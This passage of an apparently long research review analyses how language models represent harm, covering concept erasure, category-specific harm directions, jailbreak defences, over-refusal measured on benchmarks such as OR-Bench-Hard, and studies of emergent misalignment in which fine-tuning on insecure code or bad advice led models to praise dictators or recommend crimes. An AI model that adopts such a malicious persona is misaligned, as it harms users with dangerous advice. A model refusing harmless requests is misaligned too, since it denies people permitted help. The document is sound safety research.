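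Erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at the next, so erasers fitted separately to an unedited model may not work together. In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues fit the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, each to activations that the previous erasers have already changed. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses parts of speech. A less precise eraser raised the error to 3.24, so an erasure experiment can overstate how much a model depends on a concept.

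The class averages are equal only on the prompts used to fit the eraser. If a researcher fits it to plain requests, jailbreaks may still have a different average from harmless prompts. The guarantee can also fail within subgroups, which here are the categories of harm. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might fail to recover gender from a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses.

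### Harm that remains readable within a category

Suppose half of the harmful prompts are about violence, with vector (4, 3, 0), and half are about fraud, with vector (4, 0, 3). As before, the shared part has length 4 and each specific part has length 3. Suppose also that the matched harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), and that the model represents the topic separately, in the same way for harmful and harmless prompts.

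The pooled mean difference is (4, 1.5, 1.5). Removing the component along it leaves (0, 1.5, −1.5) for violence and (0, −1.5, 1.5) for fraud. These cancel, so the overall harmful and harmless averages are now equal, which is the usual standard for successful erasure. But among prompts about violence, the harmful and harmless averages are still 2.1 apart. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a probe for harmful violence has an AUROC of 0.93, down from 0.9998 before erasure. With eleven such categories, the remaining difference for each category has length 2.9 and the AUROC is 0.98.

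These remainders point in opposite directions, so a linear classifier can't use them on the mixed set, but a later layer could by combining each remainder with the topic. After removing a pooled harm direction, researchers should test new probes within each category as well as on all prompts together. Llorente-Saguer's low AUROC after removal came from a mixed set, so it doesn't rule out large category-specific components.

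He et al. found the same effect in images. After they used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that if a task label and the erased attribute are associated, no erasure can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group while keeping any linear signal for the task. If weapons come up more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, for instance, erasing harm overall must either remove the linear signal for weapons or leave harm linearly readable within topics. Matched pairs avoid this conflict by making each topic equally common in harmful and harmless prompts.

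He and colleagues solve this by removing the mean difference within every group. For eleven unrelated specific parts, that would mean removing eleven directions, which would remove the general component along with the specific ones. This would be useful for erasing harm thoroughly but would leave nothing with which to study the specific parts.

### An argument that erasing harm is impossible

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that perfect erasure of harmful concepts is infeasible in general non-linear settings. According to their theorem, any non-constant function that makes activations statistically independent of harm must distort them more than replacing every activation with the overall average would. Erasing harm perfectly with the least distortion would therefore erase all other information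 too.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm (1 or −1) and one for topic (2 or −2), with all four combinations equally common. Setting the harm number to 0 and keeping the topic number makes the result independent of harm, with a mean squared change of 1. Replacing both numbers with their averages gives a mean squared change of 5. The proof wrongly assumes that an output independent of harm must be constant among harmful prompts and constant among harmless ones, but in this example it still varies with topic within each group.

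In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) assume that an activation depends on a concept and on other information independent of it. Under this assumption, an erased representation has kept all the other information if it is independent of the concept and the original activation can be reconstructed exactly from it and the concept's value. If the other information is related to the concept, however, part of it reveals the concept, so no method can erase the concept completely and keep all the other information. In their simulations, only a little information was lost when the relation was weak.

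Topics and harm are probably related in most collections of prompts, so perfectly erasing harm would also remove some information about topic, but not necessarily everything else the model knows. This loss is also hard to measure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information a perfect eraser can keep, but its method is guaranteed to work only when the distribution of representations is known and the representations take a finite number of values.

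Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, concept concentration, that changes the training data. For each harmful request, GPT-4o writes a response in which it reasons about the request, names the concepts involved and checks which are unsafe before refusing. This is meant to gather harm into a linear subspace that simple interventions can control. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by learning small vectors to add to its attention outputs. With ordinary responses in the training data, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 44.9% of the time on average. With the new responses, they succeeded 10.4% of the time, and average performance on mathematics and programming was about the same (44.3%, compared with 43.6%).

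The defence clearly works better, but the reason is less certain. Another kind of written reasoning reduced the average to 17.1%, so much of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering. The evidence that harm becomes more linear is mainly a two-dimensional plot of the activations. The accompanying proof shows that the covariance between activations and the harm label lies along the classifier's weights, but for a yes-or-no label this covariance is always a single vector, even if much non-linear information remains.

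In one comparison, every harmful request received the same generic concept, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", instead of one specific to that request, and all six kinds of jailbreak succeeded more often. Naming the particular harm may help a model resist jailbreaks more than just marking a request as harmful. But writing the same phrase every time also gives a model less practice in examining requests, which could equally explain the difference.

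### Eleven category residuals

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (September 2026), Soyeon Park and colleagues removed the general harm component from the vectors for particular kinds of harm and tested what remained. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had 100 matched pairs of questions for each of CatQA's 11 categories, with 20 pairs from each subcategory. In one pair, the harmful question was how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund, and the harmless one was how to file one's own tax refund correctly.

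They computed a mean-difference vector for each category at the last token of the instruction, at every layer. A separate set of 100 pairs, spread roughly evenly over the categories, gave the general harm vector. The category residual is

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

where v_c is the vector for category c and v̂_g is the general vector scaled to length one. By construction, each residual is at right angles to general harm at the same layer.

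They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The vectors may therefore contain some refusal as well as harm, although they come from the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness mattered more.

Park and colleagues used the reply-inversion task to test whether the residuals represent harm. They added each residual to harmless Alpaca requests and measured how much more often the model answered "Certainly", which in this task means that the request could cause harm. They set the steering strength to 0.25 times the length of the general vector in Gemma and Llama, but to 0.6 times in Qwen because 0.25 had little effect there. Effect sizes therefore aren't comparable between models.

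| Effect on harm judgements | Category residuals |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Small increase | child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or close to none | malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The general vector seems to contain most of what makes a fraud request look harmful, and the fraud residual may mostly represent the subject matter. The residuals for hate and adult content contain information about harm that the general vector misses. Several residuals had little effect, so steering at this strength does not by itself make models classify everything as harmful.

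In a separate test, Park and colleagues added the residuals to harmless requests and counted how many the model then refused. They ranked the categories by each effect and compared the rankings between models, using Spearman correlations:

| Models compared | Harm judgements | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

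The residuals that make a request look harmful are largely the same across models, but those that cause refusal vary more. For example, the adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. With 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 is just within the range that chance produces 95% of the time.

The high correlations for harm judgements suggest a pattern that doesn't depend on one company's training, but they could also partly reflect the prompts. If the harmful and harmless versions differ more in wording for adult content than for fraud, all three models would receive a stronger signal for adult content. Repeating the experiment with new harmless requests gave similar results, but the vectors still came from the original pairs. A new, independently written set of pairs would be a better test.

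Within each model, residuals that made requests look more harmful also tended to cause more refusals, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, but there were exceptions. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused only 1.0% of requests (about one) to be refused. The illegal activity residual raised harm judgements by only 5.1 points but caused 7.1% of requests (about seven) to be refused. With so few refusals, the difference between the two refusal rates is uncertain. The gap between the hate residual's large effect on harm judgements and its small effect on refusals is much harder to attribute to chance, and fits the view that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

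### Residuals that raise general harm later on

Park and colleagues also added each residual at one layer and measured the activation's cosine with the general harm vector at later layers. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions orthogonal to that vector did. The effect was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with steering strength.

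The general harm vector can change direction between layers, so a residual at right angles to it in layer 15 might point partly along it in layer 20, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. The general vector is close to the average of the category vectors, so the category-specific parts of the eleven residuals should roughly cancel, apart from sampling error. If later layers acted linearly, increases for some categories would come with decreases for others. Most categories increased, so later layers probably respond non-linearly, perhaps by passing on signals for particular harms only when they are strong enough.

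If a researcher removes the general harm direction at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from the hate-specific signal still present in a request about hate. Removing the direction at every layer would prevent that, but it would also remove some of the hate-specific signal's effect, so the experiment could make the general direction look more important than it is.

### Do the residuals fit a bifactor model?

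The residuals partly support a bifactor model, because the general vector does not account for all the harm in hate and adult content. For the five categories with weak residuals, a single general factor might be enough. The formula makes the residuals perpendicular to the general harm vector, so their being perpendicular is not evidence for the model.

The experiment also doesn't show how large the specific parts are, because Park and colleagues scaled every residual to the same length before steering. If the fraud residual made up 5% of the fraud vector's squared length and the hate residual 50% of the hate vector's, the steering would still have used both at the same strength. Reporting each residual's share of its category vector, after correcting for sampling error, would come closer to estimating loadings.

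The design has only two levels, general harm and the 11 categories, so a residual also includes anything a category shares with only a few others. If violent harms form an intermediate group, the residuals for the physical harm category and the hate, harassment and violence category would both contain that group's component. Hate and adult content might form another group, since the published example for each is a request to write offensive material, while the examples for fraud, malware and privacy violation are requests for instructions. If most of the pairs used for the general vector involved requests for instructions, a shared component for offensive writing would remain in the residuals.

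The cosines between residuals could reveal such groups, but Park and colleagues don't report them. If there were no groups, the cosines would not be exactly zero. When K residuals of equal length L sum to zero, the squared length of their sum is

0 = KL² + K(K − 1)L²c

where c is their mean cosine, so c = −1/(K − 1). For 11 categories this is the −0.1 given earlier. A pair of residuals with a cosine of 0.4 would be good evidence of an intermediate group, while a cosine of −0.1 would not mean that a model treats two harms as opposites.

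Sampling error raises the cosines because all the residuals come from subtracting the same estimate of general harm. In the example with shared parts of length 4 and specific parts of length 3, an error of length 1 in each measured vector would raise the mean cosine from −0.1 to about 0.01. A small positive cosine would therefore be weak evidence of a group. Researchers could reduce this bias by estimating the general vector from many more pairs.

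The rise in general harm at later layers is a bigger problem for treating the components as separate causes. In a bifactor model, the factors are uncorrelated across prompts, but one representation could still influence another. Wollschläger and colleagues' condition of representational independence rules out such influence, and the residuals appear to fail it. General harm in later layers may be partly a sum of specific signals from earlier ones, whereas in the higher-order model the general factor influences the groups.

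These tests all add residuals to harmless requests. They show that a specific signal can make a request look harmful to the model, but not that the model relies on that signal to recognise real hate speech or fraud. Researchers could test this by removing the general direction from harmful requests at every layer and asking the model whether each request could cause harm. If the specific parts matter as the steering results suggest, the model should still recognise hate and adult content more often than fraud.

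### Can safety be separated from general ability?

Erasing harm from a model, or protecting what the model has learned about avoiding it, is useful in practice only if the model's other abilities stay intact. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of a model specific to safety and did not find one. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, mostly by examining changes in weights.

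For each model, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and found the main directions of the difference. They did the same for models they had trained specifically to be safe. They then fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. The main directions accounted for similar shares of the weight changes from both kinds of training. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the weights along them more than mathematics did.

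For both kinds of training, keeping only the part of a change along these directions had a larger effect than keeping a random part of the same size. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 50% for random ones. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80, compared with 1.66 for random ones. Any training seems to be effective along these directions.

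Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. They then tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting change by filtering out the main directions from earlier safety training. As they removed more of these directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. This is a serious problem for defences that filter fine-tuning in this way, but it doesn't show that every filter would fail, since the study didn't search for the directions that best separate harm from mathematics.

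For activations, they compared prompts about mathematics with two sets of harmful prompts. They found the main directions of each set and measured how much these overlapped:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets of directions) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful prompts overlapped with mathematics more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

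This measure can't support such a strong conclusion about activations. Suppose activations on harmless prompts are scattered along a line around −5, and those on harmful prompts along the same line around 5. Both sets have the same main direction, so their overlap is 1, but a threshold at 0 separates them almost perfectly. The measure compares the directions in which activations vary most within each set, while a probe needs only one direction along which their averages differ. In the 12 models that Llorente-Saguer tested, the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the leading principal component of activations on harmless prompts, so an analysis of the largest components could easily miss it.

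Another reason the results on weights are compatible with successful steering is that steering changes activations at chosen layers in one fixed model. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that this can control refusal, which they describe as local control. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace affects only safety and survives further training. Fine-tuning could change refusal by slightly altering many weight matrices, even if all the alterations affect the same direction in activations.

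A general harm direction, or one for hate or fraud, can therefore be real and useful for steering without corresponding to a removable set of weights. To test whether such directions are stable, researchers would need to find them before and after fine-tuning, then check whether the old ones still change the fine-tuned model's judgements without reducing its other abilities.

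## Fine-tuning on one kind of harm and its spread to others

Fine-tuning can also test whether kinds of harm are connected in a model's behaviour. If training a model to give harmful answers about one subject makes its answers about other subjects harmful too, something in the model must link those subjects. Such a link in behaviour is different from the ability to recognise harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied probes from the original models to 138 copies fine-tuned on harmless data. The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in every copy, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, although one copy complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

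### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for the same code for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

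Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Incorrect answers in each field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model was asked how to make money quickly and first suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This is evidence against the explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment.

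*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and models mastered the training task before they became misaligned. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment, so rates are hard to compare between studies.

### Where misalignment directions converge

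In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common cause of misalignment in models fine-tuned on different datasets, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. These directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Removing one model's direction from another model's activations also reduced the second model's misalignment.

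Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

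Replacing the outputs of a copy's top five attention heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. This is good evidence that the top heads matter, although the test used only nine prompts. The overlap between copies is less certain, because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written.

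All three datasets also consist of bad advice to someone asking for help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from a wider range of training data:

| Training data | Model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
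| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" include harmless ones, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Yet the direction from this dataset was closer to the medical direction than was the direction from the same medical advice written as code. The format of the training data therefore seems to affect these directions at least as much as the harm in it. Format also affects how far misalignment spreads, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

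Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a single direction for misalignment. The increase is odd because the insecure-code direction is nearly at right angles to the medical one, so removing it should leave the medical one almost unchanged at that layer. Removing random directions would show whether the increase is specific to insecure code.

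### Narrow and general solutions

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, published in 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues forced this narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + β × (change in predictions on other subjects)

The penalty is a KL divergence, weighted by a constant β, that measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while staying aligned on other subjects, so a narrow solution exists.

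The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, reaching a lower loss on the medical data for a change of the same size. It was also more stable. Adding random noise to the learned change raised its loss less, and when training continued without the penalty, the narrow solution drifted back towards the general one.

The earlier example of harm vectors with shared and specific parts shows why a general solution can require a smaller change than a narrow one. Suppose the vectors for fraud and violence are (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), and fine-tuning adds one vector to every activation. Suppose also that the harmfulness of answers on each subject rises by the dot product of the added vector with that subject's vector. The shortest addition that raises harmfulness on fraud by 1 is (4, 3, 0)/25, which has length 0.2. It also raises harmfulness on violence by 0.64. An addition that uses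 only the part specific to fraud leaves harmfulness on violence unchanged, but to raise harmfulness on fraud by 1 it must be (0, 1/3, 0), which is 1.7 times as long. Training that favours small changes would therefore raise harmfulness on both subjects, even though a narrow solution was available.

The shared part in this example could represent harm, but it could equally represent a careless tone that makes bad answers more likely on every subject.

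*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate during training instead of adding a penalty. It tested 29 schedules on one model and one dataset, and none combined a similar or lower training loss with better alignment on other subjects. This fits the idea that ordinary training favours the general solution.

Misalignment can nevertheless stay narrow without a penalty. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to share research data. Misaligned answers to questions about users' personal data then rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, raised misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training for one area mostly had little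 effect on the others, and the misalignment directions for gender equality, privacy and physical safety were nearly at right angles to each other.

Harmful behavior in different areas therefore doesn't always come from a shared direction. The comparison with emergent misalignment is imperfect, since these models learned from appropriate answers instead of harmful ones. Bakman and colleagues attribute the spread to similarity between the training and test questions, whose activations were similar before training and changed in similar ways during it. Subtracting the test questions' average activation during training reduced misalignment in most cases.

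### One evil persona or several traits

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas, or simulated characters. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen that character, which then affects answers on every subject.

To look for such characters, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked out the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The feature became more active in every misaligned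 model they examined, whatever the subject of the training data.

This looks like a general component, but other features affected different behaviours. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a satire feature did lead to factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. These differences don't follow the usual categories of harm, because the toxic persona could affect both fraud and violence, while a satirical persona might make a model wrong about many harmless subjects.

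*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, derived separate vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each vector came from comparing a model's activations when prompted to show the trait and when prompted to avoid it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that fine-tuning produced. In *Persona Vectors*, "evil" means intending harm out of malice, so a confidently wrong medical answer might reflect hallucination instead.

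Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers in one field, such as health. Each model's trained trait also appeared in other fields, though evil appeared most weakly. If sycophancy spreads at least as easily as evil, harmful answers can spread without a special representation of harm.

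Training data that causes misalignment may not register as evil in the original model's activations. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared the activations for two sets of training texts about seven false facts. The set that led to misalignment scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, but tended to score lower on evil and callousness.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, abuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. One component explained 77.5% of the variance in the changes in behaviour, and all eight behaviours loaded positively on it. The next two components explained 9.8% and 4.1%, and mostly reflected deception and weapons.

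This result is weaker evidence for a general factor with some specific ones than it seems, because Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average. The components therefore describe how models differ after the same training. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, the average change was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, where the fine-tuning method may have had little effect. Such differences between models can produce a large general component even if each behaviour has its own cause.

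The changes also varied across behaviours in ways a single score does not capture. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on tasks that were not necessarily harmful made its answers riskier on average for fraud and disinformation, but safer for copyright.

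### A general representation or a shared way of answering

The spread has two plausible explanations. Models may have a general representation of harmful conduct, and training on one kind of harm may strengthen it. Or training may change how the model answers questions on many subjects, for example by making its advice confident but careless. In the second case, bad answers about medicine and finance would become more common together even if the model represented their harms separately.

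Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are the best evidence here for a shared representation that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and took the difference in activations, so the wording of the answers couldn't have produced the difference. The four main dimensions of these differences overlapped by 0.513 between unrelated subjects, including code, while random subspaces overlapped by 0.0008.

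Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model raised them as high as 45.4%. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. The shared subspace may therefore represent a generally reckless way of answering as much as it represents harm.

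Li and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. Misalignment was greater on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. Prompting a model to be evil produced no such consistent relation. A general evil persona should not depend so much on whether a question resembles the training data. But a general representation could still be involved if prompts that resemble the training data activate it more strongly.

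Misaligned models may also resemble each other partly because of fine-tuning itself, rather than misalignment. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked four models along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in how fine-tuning moved the models. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama models that had moved equally far along the axis gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time, so distance alone doesn't show how misaligned a model is.

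The content of the answers still matters. Domingues and colleagues trained control models, in most cases on the same prompts with good answers. The average change was −0.023 for the control models and 0.233 for the misaligned models, so fine-tuning itself can't explain most of the spread. But these controls don't separate the effect of harm from that of carelessness, because the good answers were neither harmful nor careless.

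If recognising and committing harm used the same representation, the misalignment direction should also resemble the harmfulness direction for requests. These studies don't report the angle between the two. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it put harmful examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model gave broadly misaligned answers 20.3% of the time when the prompt told it to follow the examples, and never when the prompt was neutral. The direction for the combined effect of the harmful examples and this instruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction for harmful content. But steering along the combined direction didn't reliably change misalignment, so that direction may not be the cause.

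There is reasonably good evidence that different kinds of bad advice share a component, but weaker evidence that this component represents harm. It might instead represent a shared way of answering. To test this, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on fraud and on violence, each written both as advice and as code. They could fine-tune other copies on equally careless but harmless answers, such as wrong facts about chess openings, in the same two formats. If a general representation of harmful conduct causes the spread, the fraud and violence directions should be closer to each other than to the chess direction in both formats. If a shared way of answering causes it, the directions should group mainly by format, and the copies trained on careless chess answers should also become careless about fraud and violence.

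## Factor analyses of how models answer harmful requests

Researchers can also look for a general component of harm without retraining a model or reading its activations. They give the same harmful requests to many models and record which requests each model refuses. If models that refuse more requests about fraud also refuse more about violence, a single tendency might explain both. Three studies from 2026 tried to count such tendencies. One found that a single tendency was nearly enough to explain the refusals, another needed three, and the third found that one was not enough even within a single benchmark.

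### From a table of answers to dimensions

The data form a table with a row for each model, a column for each prompt (an "item") and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a safe or unsafe answer. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, predicts each cell from a property of the model and two properties of the item:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's "ability", in this case its tendency to answer safely. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model answers safely half the time, and the discrimination a sets how quickly the probability rises with ability. For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with θ = 1 answers safely 50% of the time and a model with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. A more complex one adds a minimum probability of a safe answer. With several abilities, the formula becomes

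P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + c)

where c reflects how easy the item is, and the discriminations play the part of loadings.

Exploratory factor analysis looks for factors in the correlations between columns, without information about which columns belong together. Differences in difficulty can distort its results. Suppose 50% of models refuse one request, 90% refuse another, and every model that refuses the first also refuses the second. A single ability explains this pattern perfectly, yet the two columns correlate at only 0.33. Item response theory avoids the problem by estimating difficulty separately.

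The three studies use different measures to decide how many dimensions to use. The *eigenvalue ratio* divides the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix by the second largest, and a common rule treats data as one-dimensional if the ratio is above 3. This rule is lenient. The nine harm scores in the earlier worked example pass it with a ratio of 4 (eigenvalues of 4.8 and 1.2), although a one-factor model fits them badly.

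RMSEA and CFI both use χ², a statistic that grows with the mismatch between the observed correlations and those a model implies. For N cases and df degrees of freedom,

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df(N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

where χ₀² and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which no variables correlate. Researchers usually want an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95.

*Held-out log-loss* measures how well a model predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Researchers hide some cells, fit the model to the rest, and average −log(p) over the hidden cells, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. The loss for a cell is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, so lower is better.

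### Nearly one dimension in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, wanted to separate a model's overall safety from the difficulty of each language and from errors in individual translations, such as a Bengali prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". They used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in ten languages and covers 18 categories of harm. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 61 model configurations, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers.

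Zhang and colleagues conclude from the eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. But with many categories, the ratio can be high even when category-specific factors are large. Suppose there are 18 categories of 17 prompts each, and prompts correlate at 0.7 within a category and 0.4 between categories, as in the worked example. The ratio is then 24, even though 43% of the variance the prompts share is specific to categories.

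A better test is whether answers still correlate after accounting for the model's overall ability. The average remaining correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different ones. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are far below 0.2, the usual threshold for concern. This is good evidence that category-specific factors are small on MultiJail, although the models answered most prompts safely, which leaves less variation for detecting such factors.

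Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is some evidence against a single underlying ability. They ranked the 18 categories by difficulty for each configuration and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. It was 0.465, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.46 between two configurations' rankings. If only one ability mattered and every item had the same discrimination, the rankings should match apart from noise. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each configuration gave well over a thousand answers per category on average. Some models may be relatively weak on particular kinds of harm, or items may differ in discrimination.

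On a second dataset, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. They ran each XSafety prompt only once. In their simulations of data generated from a single ability, the first principal component explained 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. Random variation in answers could therefore account for some of the difference between the datasets.

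### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave each language model eight ability scores. They then ran a factor analysis on these scores for 134 language models and allowed the factors to correlate.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly (RMSEA = 0.32). Two factors explained 69% (CFI = 0.88), and three explained 77% (CFI = 0.97).

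| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a high score means that a model answers them. Its scores had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Including over-refusal did not add a dimension because the benchmark is at the opposite end of the first factor. A model that refused everything would score highest on that factor, so it measures readiness to refuse more than skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

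The same may be true of the single factor on MultiJail. The dataset was meant to contain only harmful prompts, but GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Refusals of these prompts are still counted as safe.

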